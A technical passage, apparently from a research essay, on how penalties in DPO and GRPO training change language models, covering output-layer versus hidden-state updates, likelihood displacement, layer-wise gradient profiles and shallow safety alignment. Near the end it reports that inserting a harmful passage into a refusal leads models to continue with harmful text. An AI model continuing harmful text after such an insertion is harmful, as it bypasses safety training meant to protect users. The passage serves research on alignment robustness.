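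The hidden states for different contexts should also move apart only once the output earns a reward in some context, as "descend" does when the agent first benefits from a ladder. Until then, the output is wrong in every context the model encounters, so every penalty lowers its probability and the model gains nothing by telling the contexts apart. If the hidden states move apart while the output is still being suppressed everywhere, Zabounidis and colleagues' explanation that the separation is a by-product is more likely.

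Under both the blocking view and the sharpening view, a penalized output should return quickly in later training, so distinguishing them requires a comparison with a model that never received the penalties. If the penalties only block the output, they at best leave the features as they were, and the penalized model should relearn no faster than the original model learns from the same rewards. It could learn faster if the penalties sharpened the features. Roger's setup would allow a direct version of this test, by comparing how quickly the model learns to produce the penalized passwords after "reverse" with how quickly it learns passwords it has never seen.

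## Output layer or hidden state: two routes for one penalty

A penalty can lower an output's logit by changing that output's row of W or by changing h, and ordinary training does both. Changing only the row is pure blocking, since h still carries all its features. Changing h may damage those features or leave them intact, depending on how h changes in other contexts.

### The two gradients

Write p for the vector of probabilities and e_a for the vector that has a 1 for output a and a 0 for every other output. The gradient at the logits is then e_a − p. Since z = Wh, the chain rule gives one gradient for W and another for h:

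∇_W log p_a = (e_a − p)hᵀ

∇_h log p_a = Wᵀ(e_a − p)

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) derive the same pair. They treat each context's h as a set of numbers the optimizer can adjust freely, a simplification called the unconstrained features model. In a real network, a context's h changes only when the weights of earlier layers change.

A penalty with step size s moves W and h against these gradients. The logits then change by

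Δz = −s‖h‖²(e_a − p) through W

Δz = −s WWᵀ(e_a − p) through h

where ‖h‖² is the squared length of h, the sum of its squared entries. For small steps, the two changes add up.

### If only the output layer changes

As in Ren and Sutherland's classifier, updating W changes the logits by the free-logit step scaled by ‖h‖², so the threshold rule and the squeezing effect still apply. A linear or flexible probe trained on h gives the same readings after this update because h hasn't changed.

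The new W also applies in every other context. If another context has the hidden state h′, its logits change by

Δz′ = −s(h·h′)(e_a − p)

The vector e_a − p comes from the penalized context, so the other context's probabilities don't affect the shift in its logits. The shift is proportional to the inner product h·h′. In the multiple-choice model, the penalties fell on a prompt with the hidden state (2, 1), whose squared length is 5. A prompt with the hidden state (0, 1) has an inner product of 1 with it and receives one fifth of the shift. The smallest change to C's row therefore lowered C's logit by 3 on the first prompt and by only 0.6 on the second.

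This kind of overlap causes the valid action suppression that Zabounidis and colleagues describe, and it seems to be normal in language models. Razin and colleagues found that over 99% of the inner products between the hidden states of different responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on a standard preference dataset. Between prompts on the same subject, every inner product was positive in all three models they checked. A penalty through W therefore pushes the output down almost everywhere to some extent, although we can't tell how far from the sign of an inner product alone.

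Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, use the same matrix W to turn input tokens into vectors and to compute logits. In those models, changing W also changes the first layer's input, so h can't stay exactly the same.

### If only the hidden state changes

The gradient for h can also be written as the output vector of a (its row of W, here w_a) minus the average output vector:

Wᵀ(e_a − p) = w_a − Σ_b p_b w_b

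A penalty moves h in the opposite direction, which lowers the logit of every output whose vector points the same way. Suppose a model has to respond to a statement with "Never", "No" or "Yes". Their probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and their output vectors are (1, 0), (0.9, 0.44) and (−1, 0). "Never" and "No" have similar vectors because they have similar meanings, and "Yes" points the opposite way. If the model receives a penalty for "Never", the gradient for h is

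0.6·(1, 0) − 0.4·(0.9, 0.44) − 0.2·(−1, 0) = (0.44, −0.176)

so h moves by (−0.44, 0.176) at a step size of 1. Taking the inner product with each output vector gives the logit changes in the table. For comparison, the step through W also has size 1 there (s‖h‖² = 1).

| | Never | No | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Logit change through W alone | −0.60 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
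| Probability afterwards | 21% | 56% | 23% |
| Logit change through h alone | −0.44 | −0.32 | +0.44 |
| Probability afterwards | 30% | 34% | 36% |

When the penalty on "Never" updates the output layer W, most of the lost probability goes to "No", the likelier alternative. When it updates the hidden state h, "No" falls along with "Never", and "Yes" becomes the most likely answer even though it started with half the probability of "No". The squeezing effect depends only on how likely the alternatives are, while the update through h also depends on which outputs the model represents as similar, so it can send probability to an answer with the opposite meaning.

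### What determines the split

To first order, the two routes together lower log p_a by

s( ‖h‖²‖e_a − p‖² + ‖Wᵀ(e_a − p)‖² )

The first term comes from the update to W and the second from the update to h, so the split depends on the squared length of h compared with the size of WWᵀ in the direction e_a − p. In the example, the hidden state that produces the starting probabilities is about (0.35, 0.08), with a squared length of 0.126. The terms are 0.07 and 0.22, so W accounts for 24% of the fall in log-probability. If h had a third entry of 1 that no output vector uses, the probabilities would be the same, but the squared length would rise to 1.126 and W's share to 74%. "No" loses probability if the squared length is below about 0.23 and gains if it is above.

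The split also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we double h and halve W, every logit stays the same, but the effect through W quadruples and the effect through h falls to a quarter. In the original example, W's share then goes from 24% to 83%. Two models with identical outputs can split the effect of the same penalty differently between W and h.

In a real network, the second term has to include the weights that produce h. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to all earlier weights. The penalty then changes h by −s JJᵀWᵀ(e_a − p). Each additional trainable weight that affects h adds to this change, which favours the hidden-state route in deep networks. But most transformers normalize the last hidden state before computing logits, which keeps h from being very short and so favours the output-layer route. We therefore can't tell from the formulas alone which route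 dominates in a language model.

The optimizer also affects how much each logit changes relative to the others. Adam rescales each gradient entry by its recent size, so its first step moves every parameter up or down by about the learning rate. In the example, the update to W changes the logits by −0.43, +0.43 and +0.43 times the learning rate. The logits for "No" and "Yes" rise equally, so the step renormalizes their probabilities without squeezing, keeping the ratio between them the same.

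Through h, the same step changes the logits by −1, −0.46 and +1 times the learning rate, so "Yes" still gains most. For the penalized output, the effect through W is 43% as large as the effect through h, compared with 17% under plain gradient descent. Adam also reduces the influence of scale, since doubling h and halving W changes the ratio of the two effects by a factor of 4 instead of 16. Later steps are less extreme because the running averages mix gradients from many prompts.

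### When a probe can't notice the change

A change in the hidden state h doesn't have to remove information. If training adds the same vector d to h in every context, a linear probe's weighted sum v·h changes by v·d. Shifting the probe's threshold by v·d then gives the same results as before.

The outcome differs if the shift occurs only where the feature is present. In the multiple-choice model, the hidden state h is (2, 1) with the hint and (2, 0) without it. One penalty on C after the hint, with a step size of 1, moves h by about (0.26, −0.88).

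| | With the hint | Without the hint | Difference in the second entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Shift in both contexts | (2.26, 0.12) | (2.26, −0.88) | 1 |
| Shift only with the hint | (2.26, 0.12) | (2, 0) | 0.12 |

The model's answer after the hint is the same in the last two rows, with C at about 12%. In the second row, the hint is as easy to read as before. In the third row, most of the difference in the second entry is gone, so a probe would need to rely on the new difference in the first. Even a little noise in the activations would then make the hint much harder to read.

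Which of these happens depends on whether the earlier layers can produce a shift for hinted prompts alone, and on whether training favors such a shift. Rewards counteract a common shift only if C is also the right answer to some prompts without the hint. Lee and colleagues measured an offset in GPT-2 that was similar across prompts, so it is closer to the second row.

A single penalty also moves a free h only along the direction of w_a minus the average output vector, so information that h stores at right angles to this direction doesn't change. In a real network, however, the factor JJᵀ can spread the change into other directions.

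### Likelihood displacement

DPO provides a test of the hidden-state route that the squeezing effect can't explain. If both responses are single tokens after the same prompt and the logits are free, the preferred token can only gain. For the actual W and h, the formula that Razin and colleagues derive can be written as follows, with + for the preferred token and − for the rejected one. The log-probability of the preferred token changes in proportion to

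(1 − p₊ + p₋)‖h‖² + (w₊ − Σ_b p_b w_b)·(w₊ − w₋)

The first term comes from W and is never negative, but the second comes from h and can be. Suppose three tokens are equally likely and have the output vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (−1, 0), and DPO prefers the first to the second. The hidden state moves in the direction (1, 0) − (2, 0) = (−1, 0), which changes the logits by −1, −2 and +1. The preferred token moves further ahead of the rejected one, so the loss falls, but the preferred token loses probability to the third. With these numbers, the preferred token still loses probability after the W term is added whenever the squared length of h is below one third.

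Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the log-probability of preferred responses during successful training. Others had noticed it and blamed limited model capacity, conflicts between many training examples, or an earlier stage of fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary by running DPO on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, but got similar results without that stage. The table gives the lowest probability that the preferred token reached during training, averaged over ten prompts.

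| Model | Training prefers | Probability of the preferred token | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

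In the rows without such gains, the lost probability went mainly to variants of the same word, such as "Yes" with a space before it. These falls are large but hardly change the model's behaviour, and Razin and colleagues call them benign. They call the others, where the two tokens had similar meanings, catastrophic, as with "Never" and "No".

These runs are strong evidence that the hidden state changed. Razin and colleagues prove that if h is fixed, the preferred token's probability can't fall in this setting. The proof assumes plain gradient descent with very small steps, but rescaling the gradient entries, as Adam does, wouldn't make it fall either, because the preferred token's row would still move in a direction that raises its logit. The experiment doesn't show whether any feature became harder to read, since a fall in "No" requires only that h moved away from the output vector for "No".

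Longer responses are more complicated because they involve many hidden states, one for each position. The changes to W from the rejected response now reach the positions of the preferred response, in proportion to the inner products between their hidden states. Razin and colleagues turn this into a score for each training pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

CHES = (Σh⁺)·(Σh⁻) − ‖Σh⁺‖²

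The sums run over the hidden states at all positions of the preferred and the rejected response. Razin and colleagues derive the score from the same theory. They set all the coefficients that depend on the model's predictions to one because most of them are positive in practice.

The score's terms come entirely from the gradient of W, although its name suggests that it measures changes to the hidden states. Displacement in long responses could therefore occur even if h stayed fixed, so it is a different kind of evidence about the hidden-state route than the single-token runs.

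To test the score, they trained three models on subsets of 512 pairs with low, medium or high scores. Preferred responses gained probability after training on low-scoring subsets and lost more probability as the subset's score rose. Neither the number of edits separating the two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted the outcome. But the score works partly because of response length. Nearly all the inner products are positive, so a long rejected response raises the score, and in high-scoring pairs the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one.

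Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and when only one was a refusal, the researchers marked it as preferred. Both models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a separate reward model chose between them. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on test prompts were similar.

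Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rates. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term that rewards the preferred response also prevented the drop, but it raised the refusal rates less. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant responses both tended to have high scores, and training on either type alone lowered the refusal rate. The models had generated the responses themselves, so sampling from the current model doesn't prevent displacement if the dataset then stays fixed.

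The shift from refusing to complying resembles the shift from "No" to "Yes", where a penalty on one answer also lowers the probability of its near-synonym. But when responses have many tokens, changes to W could also cause the shift to complying. Repeating the training once with W frozen and once with everything else frozen would show how much each route contributes.

### Correct answers that barely gain under GRPO

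GRPO also penalizes responses that resemble the ones it rewards. Deng and colleagues extend the DPO analysis to groups of responses. They call it lazy likelihood displacement when the probability of correct responses falls or hardly rises during training.

Researchers measured how a single GRPO update changes the likelihood of correct responses. A model wrote eight responses to each mathematics question, and the researchers kept the questions that had both right and wrong responses. For each of these, they reset the model to its original weights, made one update on that question alone, and recorded the average change in the log-probability of the correct responses. With a DeepSeek model of 1.5 billion parameters, correct responses became less likely on a significant portion of the questions. With two Qwen models, many correct responses became only slightly more likely.

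To test whether penalties were responsible, they repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero. On many questions, the correct responses gained several times as much. But in one of the Qwen models, some questions showed smaller gains without penalties, so the penalties were helping there. The questions with the smallest gains under GRPO had wrong responses that were nearly right, such as a full solution that miscounted in the last line, or a correct answer in the wrong format.

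A larger gain from one update didn't mean a better model after full training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.84% on five benchmarks after training without penalties, 1.3 points below the 41.14% it reached with GRPO. This is weak evidence on its own, because one problem in a 30-problem benchmark accounts for half of the difference. But it agrees with the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, in which leaving out penalties lowered accuracy.

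Deng and colleagues therefore kept the penalties but weakened some of them. They compared every token in a wrong response with each token in the correct responses, multiplying the inner product of the two hidden states by the similarity of the model's prediction errors e_a − p at the two positions. The sum of these products is the token's score, which is the amount by which a penalty on the token lowers the log-probability of the correct responses through W. Tokens with high scores were often correct steps inside a wrong solution, such as the words "odd" and "prime" in a counting problem. The method reduces the penalty on a token if its score exceeds a threshold taken from the correct responses. For these tokens, it removes the penalty entirely when the success rate is 50% and keeps nearly all of it when almost all responses are right or almost all are wrong.

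The table compares this with GRPO on the average of the five benchmarks, in percent.

| Model and training data | Untrained | GRPO | Selected penalties weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaleR | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

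Selecting which tokens' penalties to weaken seems to matter. When Deng and colleagues weakened all penalties for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by the same rule, the average score fell to 40.0%, below plain GRPO. But the averages give small benchmarks as much weight as large ones. For the 3B model, the entire gain comes from two sets of about 30 and 40 problems, and its scores on two of the three larger sets fell.

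Deng and colleagues justify ignoring the terms for the output vectors partly on the ground that hidden states reflect all the layers below W. Hidden states do reflect those layers, but the hidden-state terms in the score, like those in CHES, come from the gradient of W. These terms had some predictive value. When Deng and colleagues ranked questions by a group version of the score, half or more of the top ten were also among the ten questions with the smallest gains, compared with about a fifth for a random ranking. This doesn't show that updates to W caused the small gains, because responses with similar final hidden states usually have similar activations in earlier layers too, and updates to those layers would interfere in the same places.

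### Search agents whose training collapses

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) later found a much more severe form of the problem in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions by calling a search engine. Plain GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on every model, and the reward dropped to zero.

In the run they examine most closely, the log-probability of correct responses stayed flat at first, then fell slowly between steps 60 and 120 while the reward kept rising. After about step 120 it fell sharply, the gradients grew very large and training broke down. They also repeated the single-update test on checkpoints from different stages. For checkpoints between steps 120 and 140, one update made the correct responses less likely on more than half of the questions.

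They attribute this partly to penalties on good search queries. The first thing the model writes is usually a query, and a good query can still lead to a wrong answer. By step 140, the first query in about 60% of the wrong responses retrieved the same documents as a query from a correct response. The log-probability of the first query fell faster than that of the text after it. The search results were a second factor. They contain text the model would not have written, and the model's next words became less probable as the context contained more of this text.

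The fall more plausibly comes from penalties on wrong responses that use similar queries in different words, because those penalties spread through W and the shared earlier layers. Penalties on exact copies of a good query can't explain the fall by themselves. If all eight responses in a group start with the same query, the updates on it cancel. If all the correct responses and only some of the wrong ones start with it, the sum is positive and the query becomes more likely.

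The remedy adds a loss term that becomes active when the total log-probability of a query or other action has dropped since sampling. The term covers only responses with an advantage of zero or more, and it acts on the tokens that became less likely. With a weight of 0.2, training no longer collapsed on any of the four models. With a weight of 0.01, it collapsed about 20 steps later than without the term. The share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven benchmarks, rose from 35.0% to 48.0% for the 7B base model and from 31.2% to 44.0% for the 3B base model. The 3B model's relative gain is 41%, although the abstract gives 45.2%. That gain needed a variant that puts less weight on the final-answer tokens. Without that change, the 3B model reached 36.0%.

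Deng and colleagues used the published scores of the best GRPO checkpoints before the collapse as their baseline. This favours the baseline, but those runs allowed the model one more search turn. The stable training fits their explanation that falling log-probabilities drive the collapse. It also fits a simpler explanation. The added term keeps the policy near its previous version on most responses, and a general limit on how far the policy can move might stabilize training too.

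## How the change is spread over the layers

A penalty can change the last hidden state h only by changing the layers that compute it, and a language model has dozens of them. On the strong version of the blocking view, most of the change occurs in the output layer W and the last few of these layers. The usual argument is that the training signal starts at the output and weakens as it moves back through the layers.

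### How the signal passes back

Backpropagation starts from the gradient at the logits and works back one layer at a time. Each transformer layer adds its own result to the hidden state it received:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ)

The first term on the right is the skip connection, which carries the hidden state past the layer unchanged. If gₗ is the gradient at hₗ, the chain rule gives

gₗ = gₗ₊₁ + Mₗᵀ gₗ₊₁

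where Mₗ contains the derivatives of fₗ with respect to its input. Suppose the second term is always a tenth as large as gₗ₊₁. Without the skip connection, only this term would remain, and after ten layers the gradient would be ten billion times smaller. With the skip connection, the gradient grows by 10% per layer if the second term points the same way as gₗ₊₁, and shrinks by 10% if it points the opposite way. Over 27 layers, that multiplies the gradient by 13 or by 0.06. Early layers therefore do receive the signal, and it can be stronger there than at the top.

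Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, derive limits on its size under GRPO. For a sampled token a with advantage A, and leaving out the KL term, they are

c · |A| · √(N/(N − 1)) · (1 − p_a) ≤ ‖gₗ‖ ≤ d · |A| · √2 · (1 − p_a)

N is the number of possible tokens. The constant c is the product of the smallest factors by which each layer above hₗ can stretch a vector, and d is the product of the largest. The rest comes from the gradient at the logits, A(e_a − p). Its squared length is A² times the sum of (1 − p_a)² and the squares of the other tokens' probabilities. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p_a, so their squares add up to between (1 − p_a)²/(N − 1) and (1 − p_a)².

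The factor 1 − p_a explains why unlikely tokens dominate the update, but not which layers do, because it is the same at every layer. In GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles, the gradient over all weights was roughly proportional to 1 − p_a. The comparison between layers depends on c and d, which could differ by a factor of more than 200 at the first of 28 layers if each layer stretches vectors by between 0.9 and 1.1. The limits therefore allow an early peak, a late peak or a flat profile. The lower limit also doesn't guarantee that any gradient reaches h. None does if the sampled token's row of W equals the probability-weighted average of all rows, however unlikely the token is.

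The limits depend on the size of the advantage but not its sign. A penalty and an equally strong reward on the same token produce exactly opposite gradients, which have the same size in every layer. Averaged over a model's own samples, reward-only and penalty-only training have the same expected update and therefore the same layer profile. If updates from penalties do concentrate in late layers more than updates from rewards, the cause must be the tokens the penalties fall on, the noise of finite batches, the optimizer, or data that the current model did not sample.

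### Gradients, weights and activations

Researchers use three measurements to locate a change in the network, and these can point to different layers. The gradient norm measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in a layer's weights. The weight change is the distance between those weights before and after training. The activation change is the difference between the hidden states that the model computes for the same text before and after training.

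*Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction* (2025) selects layers by gradient norm, partly on the grounds that high norms suggest large weight updates. This holds for plain gradient descent but not for Adam, which rescales gradients and so evens out the step sizes. The table shows one Adam step on a three-layer network with equally many weights per layer. The example assumes that each layer's new weights add one unit to the hidden state in the same direction.

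| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation change after the layer | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The gradient is largest in the first layer, the weight change is the same in every layer, and the activation change is largest after the last layer. The activation change grows because skip connections carry every earlier change to later layers. Even if the 28 layers of a network added equally large changes in unrelated directions, the hidden state would move about five times as far after the last layer as after the first. We would therefore expect the activation change to grow with depth if training changed all layers equally.

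### Results that favour the late layers

The most detailed evidence that the change is concentrated in late layers comes from supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example responses. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used centered kernel alignment to measure how similarly two models arrange the same texts, with 1 meaning identical arrangements. In the largest OLMo2 model, this measure stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the end. The distance between the two models' average hidden states stayed below 1 in most layers and exceeded 12 in the last five.

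The second measure overstates the contrast, because the hidden states of both models are much larger in the last fifth of the layers. But kernel alignment doesn't depend on scale, and accumulation through skip connections would more naturally produce a steady rise than a jump at the end. In a separate fine-tuning run on the 13-billion-parameter model, the change in the attention weights also rose, from about 0.05 in early layers to over 0.10 in the last.

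Zhao and colleagues suggest that later layers may change more because the signal weakens as it travels back through the model, but testing this directly would require the gradients. The late changes also don't seem to be the useful ones. Training only the last fifth of the 1-billion-parameter model's layers gave a score of 13.5% on school mathematics problems, compared with 19% for training all layers. With the 7-billion-parameter model, training only the second fifth gave 37.5%, compared with 28% for training all layers.

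The output layer can receive a large share of the gradient. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on pretraining small language models, attributes the dominant share of the total gradient norm to W alone. The developers also found W the least stable layer and stabilized it by normalizing its weights. Unlike penalties, pretraining raises the probability of the correct token in every context, including many where the model is far from certain.

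Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with GRPO and a learned reward model, and tracked the weight change in each layer. The output layer reached its final distance from the starting point faster than any other group of weights. Tomihari scaled every group's final change to 1, so the comparison shows how quickly each group reached its final distance, not how far it moved.

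Tomihari also tested a method that trains W alone before the rest of the network. The idea comes from supervised learning, where Kumar and others found that fine-tuning good pretrained features under a new, randomly initialized output layer can make the model worse on unfamiliar data. Training the new output layer first leaves less error for the layers below to correct, so the features change less, which avoids some of the damage.

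The benefit of training the output layer W first did not carry over to GRPO. Training W alone improved the reward only slightly. The larger gains came once the other layers could change too, and the features then changed about as much as under ordinary GRPO. A pretrained language model already has a well-fitted output layer, which may be why training it first did so little to limit the change in the features. The result is also evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning mostly needs to adjust the output layer, although raising a reward over many prompts may require more than suppressing one output.

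### Layer profiles under GRPO

Three GRPO studies found the largest gradients or changes elsewhere. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (Sawant, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 1,000 steps on school mathematics problems, with four responses per prompt. It used LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains an adapter, a pair of small matrices, beside each one. Sawant recorded the gradient norms of these adapters.

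| Layers | Share of the gradient signal | Average per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 29.8% | 3.3% |
| 9 to 18 | 43.0% | 4.3% |
| 19 to 27 | 27.2% | 3.0% |

Under GRPO, the 30% of layers with the largest gradients carried 35.7% of the signal. Sawant compares this with a study of supervised fine-tuning by Shi and others, in which the top 30% carried over 80%. The average layer in the top group therefore received 1.3 times as much signal as the average layer outside it under GRPO, and at least nine times as much under supervised fine-tuning. However, Sawant did not run supervised fine-tuning on the same model and data, so some of the gap could come from differences in the models, the data or how each study measured importance. In both studies, the top layers are those with the most signal, which need not be the last ones.

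The profile also depends on the size of the adapters, called the rank, which was the same in every layer for the figures above. When Sawant assigned ranks at random, a layer's share of the gradient had a correlation of 0.97 with its rank. Layer 10's share, for example, fell from 3.9% to 2.9% when its rank was halved. The output layer had no adapter, so the experiment can't test whether W takes most of the change. In the detailed figures, the last layer was among the three with the largest gradients for each of the three kinds of MLP matrix, which is a small sign of a late peak.

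In *Taming the Implicit* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues avoided the adapter problem by training all the weights of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images as well as text. They applied GRPO to eight tasks in sequence and report the gradient profile for six. The profiles for remote sensing, science and finance were nearly identical and peaked in the early layers. The profile shifted when training moved on to reading text in images, and shifted most between mathematics and operating a graphical interface.

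The size of the gradient and its concentration in particular layers varied separately across tasks. Reading text produced the largest gradients, spread over many layers, whereas the interface task had a much larger share in a few layers. Each task started from the model trained on the previous one, so the profiles reflect the order of training as well as the tasks. They still make it unlikely that any fixed set of layers receives most of the GRPO signal.

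Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, looked at activations instead. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO to choose tic-tac-toe moves, and at each of several checkpoints they projected its hidden states for all 5,478 board positions onto two axes. They measured how strongly boards with different properties separated along the main axis using an F statistic, which compares differences between groups with the spread within them.

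The largest reorganization was around layer 12 of 28, while early and late layers stayed comparatively stable. Around layer 12, the statistic for whose turn it was fell from 5,285 to 316, and the one for the stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330. These statistics measure which property dominates a t-SNE projection, not how far the hidden states moved. Because t-SNE fits new axes each time, a property can leave the main axis without becoming less distinct. Classifiers trained on the raw activations identified both properties perfectly before and after training.

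Nagar and Tan sampled 11 layers, ending at layer 24, so they left out the final three. They could have missed a sharp change there, since Zhao and colleagues found the sharpest changes in the last few layers of their models.

Nagar and Tan also found where the trained model's move is determined. They ran the model on one board and replaced the hidden state at the answer position with the one from a paired board that had a different best move. At layer 25, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the replacement. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. This shows that the layers that change most need not be the ones where the answer is determined. It is not evidence that training changed layer 25, because an untrained model must also have computed its next token at the answer position by the last layers.

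The measurements suggest that supervised fine-tuning changes the late layers most, while the changes under GRPO have no consistent location. No study measured all three quantities for both methods on the same model, so the difference could come from the training method or from what each team chose to measure.

### Separating penalties from rewards

None of these studies measures separately how negative and positive updates change each layer, and every GRPO profile above combines the two. Tomihari came closest, splitting the training data into high-reward and low-reward halves, but compared output entropy rather than changes in each layer. With GRPO, each half would still contain both positive and negative updates. Zhu and colleagues and Tang and colleagues trained models with penalties alone, but compared accuracy and output diversity.

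When an update combines rewards and penalties, its profile over the layers can hide how the penalties are distributed. Suppose a group contains one correct and one wrong response, with advantages of +1 and −1. In an early layer, the gradients of their log-probabilities are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and in a late layer they are (10, 1) and (10, −1). The combined update is (0, 2) in both layers, so its profile is flat. The penalty alone is about three times larger in the late layer, but the reward cancels the component that the two responses share. A flat GRPO profile is therefore compatible with penalties that concentrate in either late or early layers.

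An experiment to settle this could use one model and one batch of sampled responses. The researchers would compute the gradient from the negative advantages alone, from the positive ones alone and from both, and record its norm in each layer, including W, each time. They would have to compare tokens of similar probability, because the factor 1 − p_a would otherwise make the group with more unlikely tokens look stronger. Repeating this over many batches would separate consistent differences from noise.

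They would then train one copy of the model with only penalties and another with only rewards, and measure the weight and activation changes in every layer on a fixed set of texts. To find out which changes matter, they could restore the original weights in one block of layers at a time. If restoring W and the last few layers brought the penalized output back but restoring earlier blocks did not, the strong version of the blocking view would hold for that case. If the reward-only copy showed the same pattern for the outputs it had raised, the concentration of changes in late layers would be a property of fine-tuning in general, not of penalties.

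The equality of expected gradients applies only to a model's own samples, so the two kinds of update have the most room to differ when the penalized responses come from a different model. Training another copy on such responses would test this case.

### Late layers and late tokens

Qi and others found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, such as the "I cannot" that opens a refusal, and called this shallow alignment. "Shallow" here refers to position in the response, not depth in the network. Every token's gradient passes back through all the layers, so an update concentrated on the first tokens can be spread over the layers in any way.

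Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the pattern with the model's confidence. Once a response has begun as a refusal, the untrained model can already predict how it continues. The same holds for a harmful answer. They assume that after the first few tokens the model gives each next token of the training response a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of the next-token probabilities then has a norm of at most

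C · √(2ε)

where C limits how sensitive the logits are to the weights. With ε = 0.01 the limit is 0.14·C, so the later tokens contribute little to the update. Lyu and colleagues prove that this persists over a fixed number of gradient steps, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, if the learning rate is small enough.

Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful response. In both kinds of response, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions, but to around 0.5 rather than nearly 1. At ε = 0.5 the formula gives a limit of C, which is weaker than the limit that holds for any probability distribution. They acknowledge that the data support only a softer form of the assumption.

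The argument also fits rewards better than penalties. Rewarding a token raises its probability, which makes the next update to it smaller. Penalizing a near-certain token has little effect at first, but each penalty lowers the token's probability and so makes the next one stronger. The later tokens of a rejected response therefore change little early in training and more as their probabilities fall. The theorem rules this out by assuming a learning rate small enough to keep the total change small.

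Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, offer a different explanation. Early tokens are part of the context for all later predictions, so the weights that process them also receive gradients from the later tokens' losses. On harmful requests, they found that the KL divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at the first tokens to about 0.5 at later ones. This measurement compares outputs, not gradients. If both models confidently predict the same next token, the divergence will be small whether or not training reached that position.

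A test by Lyu and colleagues provides better evidence that the later positions kept their old behaviour. They inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in an otherwise safe refusal and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it then produced harmful text in more than 75% of cases. Safety training had made a refusal likely at the start of the response, but it had not made the models return to refusing after a harmful passage in the middle. Neither study addresses which layers would have to change for them to do that.

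## When a silenced feature can still be read

If a penalty only blocks an output, a probe should still find the feature behind it. Samanta and colleagues tested this in a network small enough that they could see exactly what each feature adds to the hidden state. Whether the feature survived depended more on what the rest of the network was training on than on the penalty.

### Sixteen features in four dimensions

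Their network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. The input x is a list of 16 numbers, one for each feature. A feature is present 10% of the time, with a random magnitude between 0.2 and 1, and its number is 0 when it is absent. An encoder matrix E compresses the list into a hidden state of four numbers, and an output layer U rebuilds all 16:

h = Ex

x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

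ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b holds one constant, called a bias, for each output. When a feature is present, it adds its own column of E to the hidden state h. In the main experiments, features A and B have opposite columns, so they push h in opposite directions along the same line.

Samanta and colleagues trained the network to reproduce all its inputs, then penalized output B for 5,000 steps. The penalty is the square of the output, weighted 16 times as heavily as B's reconstruction error. Because that error stays in the loss, the best output when input B has magnitude t is t/17, not zero.

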